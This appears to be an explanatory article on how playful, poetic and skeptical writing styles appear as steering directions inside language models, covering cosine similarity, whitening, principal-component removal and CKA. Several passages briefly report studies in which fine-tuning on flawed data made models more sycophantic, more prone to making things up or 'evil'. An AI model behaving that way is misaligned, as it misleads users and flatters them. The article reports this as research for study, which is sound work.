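# Entanglement of Writing Styles in Language Model Representations

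## Writing styles, their directions in a model, and four kinds of entanglement

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. As it does this, it computes long lists of numbers that vary with a text's style as well as its subject. Researchers can calculate the typical difference that a given writing style makes to these numbers, and they can push the model's output toward that style by adding the difference to the numbers as the model generates text. The differences for distinct styles often overlap, and people call this overlap entanglement. They also use the word for styles that often appear together in texts, styles that a model has trouble producing separately, and styles that it learns together in training.

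Take the question "Why do cats purr?" and three short answers to it.

- Playful: "Because the engine's running, obviously. Why else would you keep one on your lap? Your cat idles when it's happy, it idles when it wants breakfast, and it'll even idle at the vet's, which is just bad manners."
- Poetic: "A small engine wakes beneath the fur, and the dark room hums with it. It may be contentment. It may be what a hurt creature does instead of singing, to keep itself company until morning."
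- Skeptical: "Because they're happy? That's what everyone says, but cats also purr when they're injured. It may be a way of calming themselves. How would you check, though, when the cat can't tell you?"

The playful and poetic answers both use an engine as a metaphor and give the cat a character (bad manners in one, loneliness in the other). The playful and skeptical answers both use contractions, questions and "you". The poetic and skeptical answers both use "may be" and leave the matter unsettled. By default, a chat assistant would answer, "Cats purr by rapidly twitching the muscles of the larynx as they breathe. They do it when content, but also when injured or stressed." Unlike this default answer, all three styled answers omit the larynx, and none opens with a flat statement of fact.

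### Style, register and trait

Style here means how something is written, as distinct from its content. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense and compares style to a filter over fixed content. The definition fits the playful and poetic styles well enough, but it fits the skeptical style less well, because doubting a claim also means asserting less. For example, the skeptical answer about cats contains no firm claim that they are content.

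Register is an older notion from linguistics. Following the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad, *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) defines it as a set of linguistic features that vary together and belong to a particular context of production. Past tenses and third-person pronouns, for example, tend to rise and fall together. In 1988 Biber developed a way to find such sets by counting 67 features across 23 registers and extracting six dimensions of variation from how the features co-occur (*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, 2026). He used factor analysis, which computes the groups of features that most often appear together in a body of texts (*Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, 2019). He named each dimension for what its features usually do. The first runs from "involved" to "informational" production and the second from narrative to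 non-narrative discourse, in the labels that *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) applies to machine-written prose.

A text's score on dimension $k$ is a weighted sum of its features,

$$D_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{67} w_{kj}\, f_j(x),$$

where $f_j(x)$ measures feature $j$ in text $x$ and $w_{kj}$ is its weight. So a dimension of register is a list of 67 weights, or, put geometrically, a direction in a space with 67 axes. A style direction in a language model is the same kind of object in a much larger space, with the awkward difference that nobody has labelled the axes.

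*Neurobiber* (2025) distinguishes register, the patterns that a situation calls for, from style, the way particular authors or groups follow those patterns or depart from them. The default answer about the larynx is in the plain explanatory register of a chat assistant, and the playful, poetic and skeptical styles each depart from that register in a different way.

A trait is a behavioural tendency, such as warmth or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Researchers study traits in models with the same tools they use for styles, and far more often, so a good deal of the evidence about style has to be drawn by analogy from studies of traits.

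### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers then run in sequence, each computing an update from that list and the lists of earlier tokens and adding it to the list. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation.

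To get a style direction, one collects texts in the style and a set of contrast texts, runs both through the model, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$v_s = \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \bar h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \bar h(x)$$

Here $D_s$ is the set of texts in style $s$, $C$ is the set of contrast texts, and $\bar h(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of text $x$. The subtraction should remove whatever the two sets have in common (for example, that they are in English or about cats) and leave what distinguishes the style.

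How much two directions overlap therefore depends on the contrast texts. Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers, plain answers averaged (1, 1), and the three styles averaged as follows.

| Style | Mean activation | Minus plain answers | Minus the mean of the other two styles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playful | (4, 2) | (3, 1) | (0, −1.5) |
| Poetic | (3, 4) | (2, 3) | (−1.5, 1.5) |
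| Skeptical | (5, 3) | (4, 2) | (1.5, 0) |

All three directions point up and to the right when measured from the plain answers. When measured from each other, they necessarily add up to zero, and no two point the same way. The model's activations are identical in both columns, and only the baseline subtracted from them differs. A claim that two styles overlap therefore means little unless the reader knows which baseline the researchers used.

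Steering runs the procedure in reverse. While the model generates text, one adds a multiple of the direction to its activations at one or more layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the text toward the style, a negative one pushes it away, and a large one makes the text incoherent. Values of $\alpha$ are not comparable between studies, because the effect also depends on the length of $v$ and on how many layers receive it. An $\alpha$ of 0.15 at every layer can have as much effect as an $\alpha$ of 1 at three layers.

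### What the early style vectors did

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, gave an early demonstration that this simple subtraction works for style. They used Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model whose activations are lists of 4,096 numbers, and three collections of text: positive and negative Yelp restaurant reviews, Reddit comments labeled for six basic emotions, and lines of Shakespeare paired with modern paraphrases. They contrasted each style with the other styles in the same collection. They also tried training a separate vector for each sentence until the model reproduced that sentence. This took up to 150 hours per collection, while recording activations took at most eight hours and worked better.

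A classifier given only the activations could distinguish positive from negative reviews from the third layer onward, and almost perfectly at layers 18 to 20, so Konen and colleagues steered at those layers. On 49 open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe a piece of artwork, steering changed the sentiment and emotion of the answers, as measured by automatic classifiers. It had almost no effect on 50 factual prompts, since an answer such as the boiling point of water leaves little room for emotion.

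The evidence for writing style in the narrower sense is thinner and consists of sample outputs. Steered toward Shakespeare, the model described happiness as a state in which the soul is "freed from the bondage of sorrow" and commends itself to the Lord. This is more flowery, but also more religious, which nobody had asked for. The Yelp direction also added unrequested content. Asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the model steered toward positive sentiment described breakfast, lunch and dinner. Happy diners presumably write more about the dishes than angry ones do, so food did not cancel out even though both sets of texts were restaurant reviews. A difference of means includes everything that distinguishes the two sets, not just the intended style.

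That study used only classifiers to judge its outputs. Diallo and colleagues, from the same German research centre, later asked people to rate steered texts. They used 19 prompts and steered an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 toward each of six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35, this time at all layers. Each of 190 participants read the 48 resulting texts for one prompt and rated every text from 0 to 7 on all six emotions and on comprehensibility.

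| Steered toward | Rating of that emotion, unsteered | Rating at the highest strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Steering worked for five of the six emotions but did not change surprise. Clarity stayed steady until a steering strength of about 0.15, then fell. The large effect sizes in the study's abstract (0.616 for disgust, out of a maximum of 1) measure the effect of the choice of target emotion. The effect of steering strength is smaller but still substantial, at 0.291 for disgust.

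Diallo and colleagues had readers rate every text on every emotion. When they steered toward anger, readers also saw more disgust and sadness; when they steered toward fear, readers also saw more sadness. An automatic emotion classifier detected the added disgust but little of the added sadness. A study that relies on such a classifier can therefore report that it changed only the intended style when human readers would notice other changes. Nobody has run a comparable test with human readers on playful, poetic or skeptical prose. These styles are similar enough to emotional tone that such spillover would not be surprising, but we don't know which of the three would spill into which.

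### The persona-vector pipeline

Labelled collections like Yelp exist for few styles. Much of the later evidence comes from a recipe that does without them. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), from the company that makes the Claude models, describes an automated pipeline that needs only a trait and a description of it, and has the model itself write the contrasting texts. Its main targets were evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), with further experiments on humour, politeness, optimism and apathy. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, followed the recipe for seven traits and set out the steps:

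1. For each trait, write five system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's question) that ask for the trait, and five that ask for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Have a second model score each answer, and keep those that reach 50 out of 100 both for showing what the prompt asked for and for coherence.
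4. Run the surviving answers through the model and average the activations over the tokens of each answer, layer by layer.
5. Subtract the mean for the opposite from the mean for the trait.

Wu and Henriksson then steered at a single layer about halfway through the model. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a slightly stricter filter, keeping a pair of answers only if the positive one scores at least 50 and the negative one scores below 50. According to *SYNC* (2026), the reason for averaging over the whole answer is that no single token carries a persona. Because both answers respond to the same prompt, subtracting them cancels the content they share.

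That second claim is a little overstated, because subtraction cancels the question but not other differences the two system prompts cause, such as in the length of the answer or how careful it is. One of Wu and Henriksson's traits is "humorous", with "serious" as its opposite. Their prompt for it includes a request for "jokes, puns, and playful language", so the resulting direction is similar to a playful one. When they steered the small model Qwen3-4B along it, the judged quality of its answers to school exam questions dropped by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering toward seriousness also lowered quality. In the larger Qwen3-32B, no trait had a significant effect. Wu and Henriksson conclude that such vectors often disrupt the model's processing more than they change its style.

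The pipeline also contrasts each style with its own opposite, so the baseline differs from style to style. The humorous direction points away from seriousness, and a skeptical direction made the same way would point away from credulity. The directions in the toy table pointed away from plain answers instead.

A comparison can also hold the words fixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how training on narrow bad behaviour makes models broadly harmful, gave a model the same answer twice, token for token. The system prompt described the speaker first as dangerously reckless and then as carefully cautious, so any difference in the activations must come from how the model represents the speaker. The study did the same with contrasts of style and of topic, and kept the four strongest directions for each kind of contrast in each of four subject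 areas. Persona and style were largely separate, with an overlap score of 0.182, against 0.513 between persona directions from different subject areas. The method therefore carries over from traits to styles, but the particular overlaps found between traits may not.

### Four kinds of entanglement

Two styles can depend on each other in at least four ways.

- In texts: the styles turn up together more often than chance would have it, or a writer who changes one disturbs the other.
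- In geometry: their directions in the model point partly the same way. The usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.
- In behaviour: inducing one style, by a prompt or by steering, changes how much of the other appears in the output. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, call such a change a cross-effect, and the name suits prompting too.
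- In learning: fine-tuning a model (training it further on a chosen set of examples) to show one style changes how much of the other it shows afterwards.

It is tempting to treat these as four readings of one underlying quantity. They come apart in every pairing.

In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a language model rewrite an author's prose to reverse one aspect of its style at a time. A second model then scored how much each aspect had changed. The intended aspect changed most in 98.5% of the vocabulary rewrites and 93.5% of the tone rewrites, so a writer can apparently change either one largely on its own. Yet the directions for every pair of aspects were strongly aligned. Some of that alignment may come from the style of the model that produced all the rewrites, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge. Structure changed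 most in only 25.5% of the rewrites meant to change it, because rearranging an argument also changes its tone and syntax. But after the researchers removed the component that all the directions share, the direction for structure pointed the opposite way from those for syntax and vocabulary.

A model's behaviour can also link styles that need not go together in texts. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three chat models to adopt styles such as concise, friendly and polite. Each model answered with and without the instruction, and one of the three, Qwen3-8B, judged which answer looked more expert. If an instruction had no effect on expertise, the styled answer would look more expert about half the time. For "concise", it did so 25.6% of the time, although a text can be both brief and expert, as surgeons' notes are. The judge may take longer answers to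 be more expert, as people often do, in which case part of the link comes from its judgments and not from the answers.

The clearest obstacle to predicting behaviour from geometry is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while steering effects may not be. On the small model Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found that steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. A single cosine for the pair cannot predict both effects. Vectors can also be aligned without having any effect. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which studies whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, the vectors for one model had cosines between 0.30 and 0.64 with each other but did not change its behaviour. The same study found a vector that worked on a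 second set of questions although it had no directional similarity to the vector built from that set.

*Inoculation Prompting* describes a toy experiment that separates entanglement in learning from the other three kinds. The experiment fine-tunes a model on answers that are always in Spanish and always in capital letters. If each training example opens with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", then once the instruction is removed, the model writes in capitals but still answers in English. It does not learn the link between the two habits, even though they always occur together in the data. Models can also learn a link that is absent from the data. Anthropic fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with mistaken solutions, and the models became more sycophantic, more prone to making things up and, in Anthropic's word, more "evil", though the solutions contained no malice.

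The Spanish experiment bears on geometry by a short argument. With or without the instruction, training starts from the same model, so the cosine between its directions for Spanish and for capitals is the same number in both cases. Without the instruction the model picks up both habits, and with it only one. Whatever that cosine is, it cannot predict both outcomes. (Researchers have tried similar training on answers that are both poetic and skeptical, with less tidy results.)

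Traits can be entangled in learning without being entangled in behaviour. Before training, asking an ordinary chat assistant for Spanish doesn't also make it write in capitals, but the ordinary version of the fine-tuning teaches the two together. Inducing a trait can even reduce how much a model learns it. Anthropic added the "evil" direction to a model's activations while training it on data that would normally have made it worse. Fitting the data then required less change to the model, and once the direction was removed, the model was less evil than if it had been trained without it.

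## Measuring how similar two style representations are

Geometric overlap comes down to an angle. For two directions $u$ and $v$, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The dot product $u\cdot v$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing it by the product of the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$. The cosine depends only on direction, so a faint style and a strong one can have a cosine of 1 if they point the same way. Opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

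Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and we rotate the space so that $u$ lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of $v$'s $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and for a random direction no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. A typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.016 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, drew 100,000 random samples in 4,096 dimensions. Ignoring signs, the cosines averaged 0.012, and only one in twenty exceeded 0.031. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore far above chance but still small, because either direction accounts for only 1% of the other's squared length.

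This chance level holds only if every direction is equally likely, and activations aren't spread that evenly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that, in a Llama model, a given layer's updates cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. The cosines between neighbouring layers' updates on unrelated tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, twice what the formula gives.

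Now take three made-up directions for playful, poetic and skeptical:

$$v_i = 0.8\,c + 0.6\,p_i .$$

Here $c$ is an axis shared by all three styles (for example, departure from the plain register of a chat assistant), and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are axes specific to each style. All four axes have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each style direction therefore has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and any two have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which comes entirely from the shared axis. In a real model we don't know $c$ in advance, and most of the problems below come from having to guess it.

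### Why raw activations look alike

It would be simpler to skip the contrast texts and compare the average activation on playful text with the average on poetic text. This doesn't work, because almost any two activations have a high cosine. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write an activation as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + \varepsilon_i ,$$

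where $f$ is the feature of interest, $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is peculiar to one text, and $b$ is an offset that every activation has, whatever the text. Suppose that $b$ has length 10 in the example and is at right angles to the other axes. Playful and poetic activations then have a cosine of 100.64/101, or 0.996. Playful and plain activations have one of 0.995. Even a style that was the exact reverse of playful would score 0.98 against it.

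Activations in real models can crowd into a narrow cone, which is usually called anisotropy. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the cosine similarity between random pairs of activations from sentences in ten languages. The average ranged from 0.86 in a small BLOOM model to 0.99 in several others, including Qwen3-8B.

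Activation that is common to all text can hide the differences between styles or genres. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and looked up the words that each average promoted most. All three lists were the same, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the model's average activation on general text, a step called mean-centring, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

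Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, report the effect of centring on UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. The average cosine between random text activations fell from 0.75 to 0.17. It didn't reach zero, probably because they subtracted the midpoint between the text average and the image average, which leaves every text activation with the same small offset. (Between text and images, the average went to −0.17, as one would then expect.)

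Centring doesn't change a style direction, because the direction is a difference between two averages and the offset $b$ cancels, as Zeng and colleagues point out. The offset therefore can't explain an overlap between two such directions.

Distances between activations also don't show whether directions agree. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image is about fifty times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence. Yet the happy-minus-sad direction for images has a cosine of 0.47 with the corresponding direction for sentences, thirty times the chance level. Styles may well behave the same way. A playful answer about cats is presumably much closer to a skeptical answer about cats than to a playful one about tax returns, but that doesn't show whether playfulness shifts answers about cats and answers about tax returns in the same direction.

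### Whitening

Even after centring, activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Holmström and colleagues found a layer of Qwen3-8B in which two directions held 98% of the variance. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) explains that such directions dominate cosine similarity, so vectors can look alike despite real differences in other directions. In the layers where two directions held nearly all the variance, those two were useless for identifying a text's language, while a simple classifier using only the remaining directions was right 96 to 99% of the time. Style could also be encoded in those remaining directions, where cosine similarity could miss it.

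Whitening rescales the space so that ordinary text varies equally in every direction. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes it as multiplying each activation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The whitened cosine is then

$$\cos_w(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}{\sqrt{(u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u)(v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v)}} .$$

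Suppose that ordinary text varies three times as much along $c$ as along the private axes. Whitening then shrinks the common part of each direction from 0.8 to 0.27, and the cosines drop from 0.64 to 0.16. If ordinary text instead varies only a third as much along $c$, the common part grows to 2.4 and the cosines rise to 0.94. Whitening divides each difference by how much ordinary text varies in that direction, so it can lower or raise the overlap between styles, but it doesn't remove what they have in common.

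The weak point of whitening is the estimate of $\Sigma$. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) computes it from 600 activations per layer. These can show variance in at most 600 directions, and a typical model has thousands. The estimated variance in all the other directions is zero, so the result depends on the small constant added to make the matrix invertible. Whitening also magnifies these directions most. This may be useful, since *Concepts Whisper* (2026) suggests that whitening helps with sentence embeddings because concepts lie in directions of low variance. But those directions also contain noise, which whitening magnifies too.

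Ong and colleagues mixed the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, a standard way to stabilize it, and then tested how well the cosines predicted cross-effects. Whitening raised the share of variance that the cosines explained from 6% to about 21% on Gemma-3-4B, but lowered it from 19% to about 16% on Qwen2.5-7B. I don't know of any way to tell beforehand whether whitening will help on a given model, so a careful study reports results with and without it.

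### The Gram matrix and its condition number

With more than two styles, it helps to put all the dot products in one table, the Gram matrix, whose entries are $G_{ij}=v_i\cdot v_j$. For directions of length 1 it is just the table of cosines:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.64&0.64\\0.64&1&0.64\\0.64&0.64&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Mix the three directions with weights $w$ whose squares add up to 1. The squared length of the mixture is $w^\top G\,w$. Equal weights give 2.28, the largest possible value, because the common parts reinforce one another. Weights that add up to zero, as in playful minus poetic, give the smallest, 0.36. These extremes are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $G$, and their ratio is the condition number:

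$$\kappa=\frac{2.28}{0.36}\approx 6.3 .$$

Directions at right angles have a condition number of 1. If one direction is an exact mixture of the others, it is infinite. For $n$ directions that all have the same positive cosine $\rho$ with one another,

$$\kappa=\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{1-\rho} .$$

The condition number therefore grows with the number of styles even if the cosines stay the same. Twelve styles whose pairwise cosines were all 0.64 would have a condition number of about 22. It also depends heavily on the most similar pair. Pan and colleagues computed directions for four values in answers about climate change (accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and the ethics of the future). In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the six cosines averaged 0.69. If they had all been equal, the condition number would have been just under 10, but it was 24.4, largely because two of the directions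 had a cosine of 0.87.

The way one extracts the directions can matter even more. Pan and colleagues got their entangled directions by subtracting activations under a neutral prompt from activations under a prompt for each value. They also trained classifiers to detect which values a question involved, and used the classifiers' weights as directions. In the same model, these had a condition number of 1.9. (They also use the Gram matrix to correct leakage between directions while steering.)

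### Removing the first principal component

If the common axis $c$ were known, subtracting each direction's component along it would leave $0.6\,p_i$ for each style, and every cosine would correctly be 0. Since $c$ is unknown, researchers estimate it from the directions themselves. The usual estimate is the first principal component, the axis that accounts for the largest possible share of their total squared length.

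In the example this axis runs along the average of the three directions, $0.8\,c+0.2\,(p_1+p_2+p_3)$. It is mostly $c$, but it also contains a little of each private axis. Subtracting each direction's component along it leaves, for playful,

$$r_1 = 0.4\,p_1-0.2\,p_2-0.2\,p_3 ,$$

and likewise for the other two. The common axis is gone, but playful now contains some negative poetic and some negative skeptical. Any two of these remainders have a cosine of −0.5, although the private parts are unrelated.

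The same thing happens with any number of directions. Let $n$ directions of length 1 have equal positive cosines. Removing the first principal component then amounts to subtracting their average, so the remainders $r_i$ add up to zero. They also have equal lengths, $s$, and equal cosines, $\rho'$. Hence

$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_i r_i\Big\rVert^2=n\,s^2+n(n-1)\,s^2\rho' ,$$

$$\rho'=-\frac{1}{n-1} .$$

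This result does not depend on what the styles mean. With two styles the cosine is −1, so any two styles look like perfect opposites. If the original cosines are unequal, the exact value no longer holds, but each remainder must still have a negative cosine with at least one other, as long as every style direction has a positive component along the removed direction. Negative cosines after this correction therefore do not by themselves show that styles oppose each other.

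The correction comes from work on word embeddings, where it does no such harm because $-1/(n-1)$ is only −0.00002 with 50,000 words. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) credits it to Mu and Viswanath, who in 2018 subtracted the mean from word vectors and removed a few top components, which mostly encoded how common a word was.

Tran and colleagues had only a few directions, one for each aspect of an author's style. After they removed the first principal component, 60% of the pairs had negative cosines. With six or seven directions, the remainders would all have cosines of around −0.2 if they were unrelated, so the negative pairs are roughly what we should expect. The 40% of pairs that did not turn negative are more informative, because they suggest that some aspects have something in common beyond what all of them share. This grouping may largely explain why structure is opposed to syntax and vocabulary.

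Their steering experiment is better evidence that the remainders matter. They kept the shared component fixed and added the combined remainders to it. On one measure of how closely the output matched the target author, the shared component alone scored 0.267. Adding the remainders raised this to 0.339, and adding them in reverse lowered it to 0.153.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, which is another reason two directions can falsely appear opposed. Pan and colleagues also used principal components to extract their four value directions. In the smaller Llama model, social justice had cosines of −0.22, −0.40 and −0.66 with the other three. Reversing the social justice direction makes all six cosines between the four directions positive, as they are in the larger Llama model.

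### What the contrast texts contribute

The choice of contrast texts can produce the same similarity of −0.5 without any correction. This can happen if the made-up directions were first measured against plain answers and are then measured again against other contrast texts.

| Contrast texts | Playful direction | Cosine with poetic or skeptical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain answers | $0.8c+0.6p_1$ | 0.64 |
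| The other two styles | $0.6p_1-0.3p_2-0.3p_3$ | −0.5 |
| Its own opposite, if that is as far from the plain register | $1.2p_1$ | 0 |
| Its own opposite, if that is otherwise plain | $0.8c+1.2p_1$ | 0.31 |

When three styles are each contrasted with the same neutral baseline, each direction includes a general "not neutral" component. Pan and colleagues seem to have found this component. In their neutral-contrast directions, the first eigenvalue was 65 to 77% of the total, and the values contributed to it fairly evenly, which they interpret as a generic "be opinionated" mode. Contrasting styles with one another cancels any component they all share. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this by subtracting the mean of all the concepts from each one.

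The right baseline depends on the question. Measuring both styles from a chat assistant's default tests whether pushing the assistant toward playfulness also moves it toward poetry. To learn whether the model distinguishes playful from poetic at all, one should contrast them with each other.

Contrasting concepts with one another distorts their cosines less when there are many concepts. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) computed directions for 171 emotion concepts, subtracting the mean of all 171 and removing some components of neutral text. Near-synonyms such as happy and joyful had cosines of 0.94 to 0.97, while the cosine between optimistic and upset was −0.83. Subtracting the mean of 171 concepts produces an average cosine of only about −0.006, so it can't explain the −0.83.

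Using the same contrast texts for two styles can also make their directions look similar when the styles have no effect on the activations. Suppose the "playful", "poetic" and "plain" texts are effectively three random samples of equal size. Both style directions still contain the plain sample's random error, with the same sign. This error makes up about half of each direction's squared length, so their expected cosine is about 0.5, whereas it would be near zero for two independent random directions. Larger samples shrink the error, but the expected cosine stays at about 0.5 if there is no real effect. This kind of shared error may have increased the alignment among Tran and colleagues' directions, since all the directions for any one author lead to the same original text.

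### Comparing whole sets of activations

A single direction for a style is an average over pairs of texts, so it can hide variation within the style. Puns, teasing and whimsy are all playful, for example, but they may change the activations in different ways. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tests for this by taking the cosine between the mean direction and the activation difference for each pair of texts. If these cosines are low, no single direction represents the style well.

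One can then describe each style by several directions and compare the subspaces they span. Principal angles do this step by step. First find the two vectors, one from each subspace, with the highest cosine. Then find the next best pair at right angles to those already found, and continue until the directions run out. Ong and colleagues summarise the result as the average of the squared cosines,

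$$\frac{\lVert U_i^\top U_j\rVert_F^2}{k},$$

where the columns of $U_i$ and $U_j$ are $k$ perpendicular directions for each style. For random subspaces it is about $k/d$.

Suppose that playful texts vary along both $c$ and $p_1$, and poetic texts along both $c$ and $p_2$. The principal angles have cosines of 1 and 0, so the two styles share one direction completely and do not share the other. These two values are more informative than a single cosine of 0.64. Averaging them to 0.5 would lose this detail, because two cosines of 0.5 have the same average. In an analysis of three kinds of sycophancy, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that two of the kinds came to share all their directions by layer 34, while another pairing remained the least aligned at every layer.

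Representational similarity analysis, which *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) traces to cognitive neuroscience, ignores directions altogether. It takes the same set of inputs in two systems, makes a table of the distances between every pair of inputs in each system, and compares the tables. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does much the same with dot products. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the activations for matching inputs, it computes the Gram matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, centres them to get $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and takes the cosine between the two tables as if each were one long list of numbers:

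$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle\tilde K,\tilde L\rangle}{\lVert\tilde K\rVert\,\lVert\tilde L\rVert} .$$

Methods such as CKA suit comparisons between two models, whose axes don't correspond. For two styles in one model, a high score means only that both styles leave the arrangement of the content intact, not that their directions overlap. Suppose playfulness adds $v_1$ to the activation for every answer and poetry adds $v_2$. The distances among the playful answers are then identical to those among the poetic ones, so CKA is exactly 1 whatever the angle between $v_1$ and $v_2$. A better use would be to compute the cosines among twenty styles in each of two models and correlate the two sets of 190 cosines. Three styles give only three pairs, too few to correlate.

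CKA can also be high for unrelated representations. When there are many more dimensions than texts, unrelated activations are nearly at right angles, so both tables are close to a multiple of the identity matrix and therefore resemble each other. For pure noise with 200 texts and 4,096 dimensions, the expected score is about 0.95. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) traces the problem to a biased estimator and notes that one method for identifying models uses only 200 samples.

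One remedy is a debiased version of CKA, which averages zero when the inputs are paired at random, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows. The other, used in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), is to shuffle which input in one system goes with which in the other, recompute the score many times, and count only what exceeds the shuffled scores. Neither remedy guarantees that the score tracks anything useful. Across 21 models, Holmström and colleagues found almost no relation between CKA and how well skills learned in English carried over to other languages. The rank correlation was 0.14 for CKA, compared with 0.90 for a measure that counts nearest neighbours.

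### A short protocol

For playful, poetic and skeptical, a sound measurement of overlap would go roughly as follows.

1. Match the content. Have several writers or models answer the same questions plainly and in each style, at similar lengths. Zeng and colleagues used 100 pairs of sentences per concept that differed only in the last word, which is too strict for styles but shows the aim.
2. Use several contrasts. Measure each style from plain answers and from the other styles, and give each style its own set of plain answers so that the directions don't share random errors. Compare any negative cosines with $-1/(n-1)$.
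3. Report several layers. In the safety-direction study, the whitened cosine between the two directions of interest fell from 0.47 at the first layer to −0.23 at layer 30. Lengths change too: Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, found that the trait with the longest vector depends on the layer. Anyone who picks the layer with the highest overlap should do the same in the controls.
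4. Check split-half reliability. Compute each direction twice, from separate halves of the texts, and take the cosine between the two versions. Most of Zeng and colleagues' directions scored at least 0.91, but a few scored as low as 0.45. If the halves agree at $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of the full direction at $2r/(1+r)$. With $r=0.6$ for both styles and independent errors, a true cosine of 0.64 would show up as only 0.48.
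5. Run random controls. Compare the cosines with those of random directions, and also with directions computed after randomly swapping the labels "playful" and "plain" within each matched pair, which keep the uneven shape of real activations. When steering, try random directions as well. Ong and colleagues found that these moved scores on a four-point scale by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, while the median significant cross-effect was 0.20 to 0.25.

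## How much the directions for different styles overlap

Nobody has published the cosine similarities between playful, poetic and skeptical directions in a language model. The closest measurements cover parts of an author's style, conversational tones and personality traits, and their results seem to conflict. In the same small Llama model, one research group found that every pair of style directions points roughly the same way, while another found directions that point in clearly opposite ways. Most of this disagreement comes from the groups' choice of contrast texts and where in the model they measured.

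### Six aspects of an author's style

Tran and colleagues computed directions in Llama-3.2-3B for tone, vocabulary, syntax, structure, perspective and figurative language. They used the rewrites described earlier, in which the model reverses one aspect of an author's style at a time, with four rewrites per aspect for each of 15 Reddit authors. To reverse tone, for example, the model made funny writing serious. To reverse figurative language, it replaced metaphors with literal description, or added metaphors if the author used none. The direction for an aspect is the average activation on the author's text minus the average activation on the four rewrites.

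All 15 pairs of the six directions had strongly positive cosines. Tran and colleagues removed the shared component (the first principal component) and measured how much of each direction's length was left. The last column below follows from their figures because the squared lengths of the shared and remaining parts add up to 1.

| Aspect | Length of the remainder | Squared length along the shared component |
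| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | 0.36 | 87% |
| Vocabulary | 0.37 | 86% |
| Syntax | 0.55 | 70% |
| Perspective | 0.82 | 32% |
| Structure | 0.83 | 31% |
| Figurative language | 0.83 | 31% |

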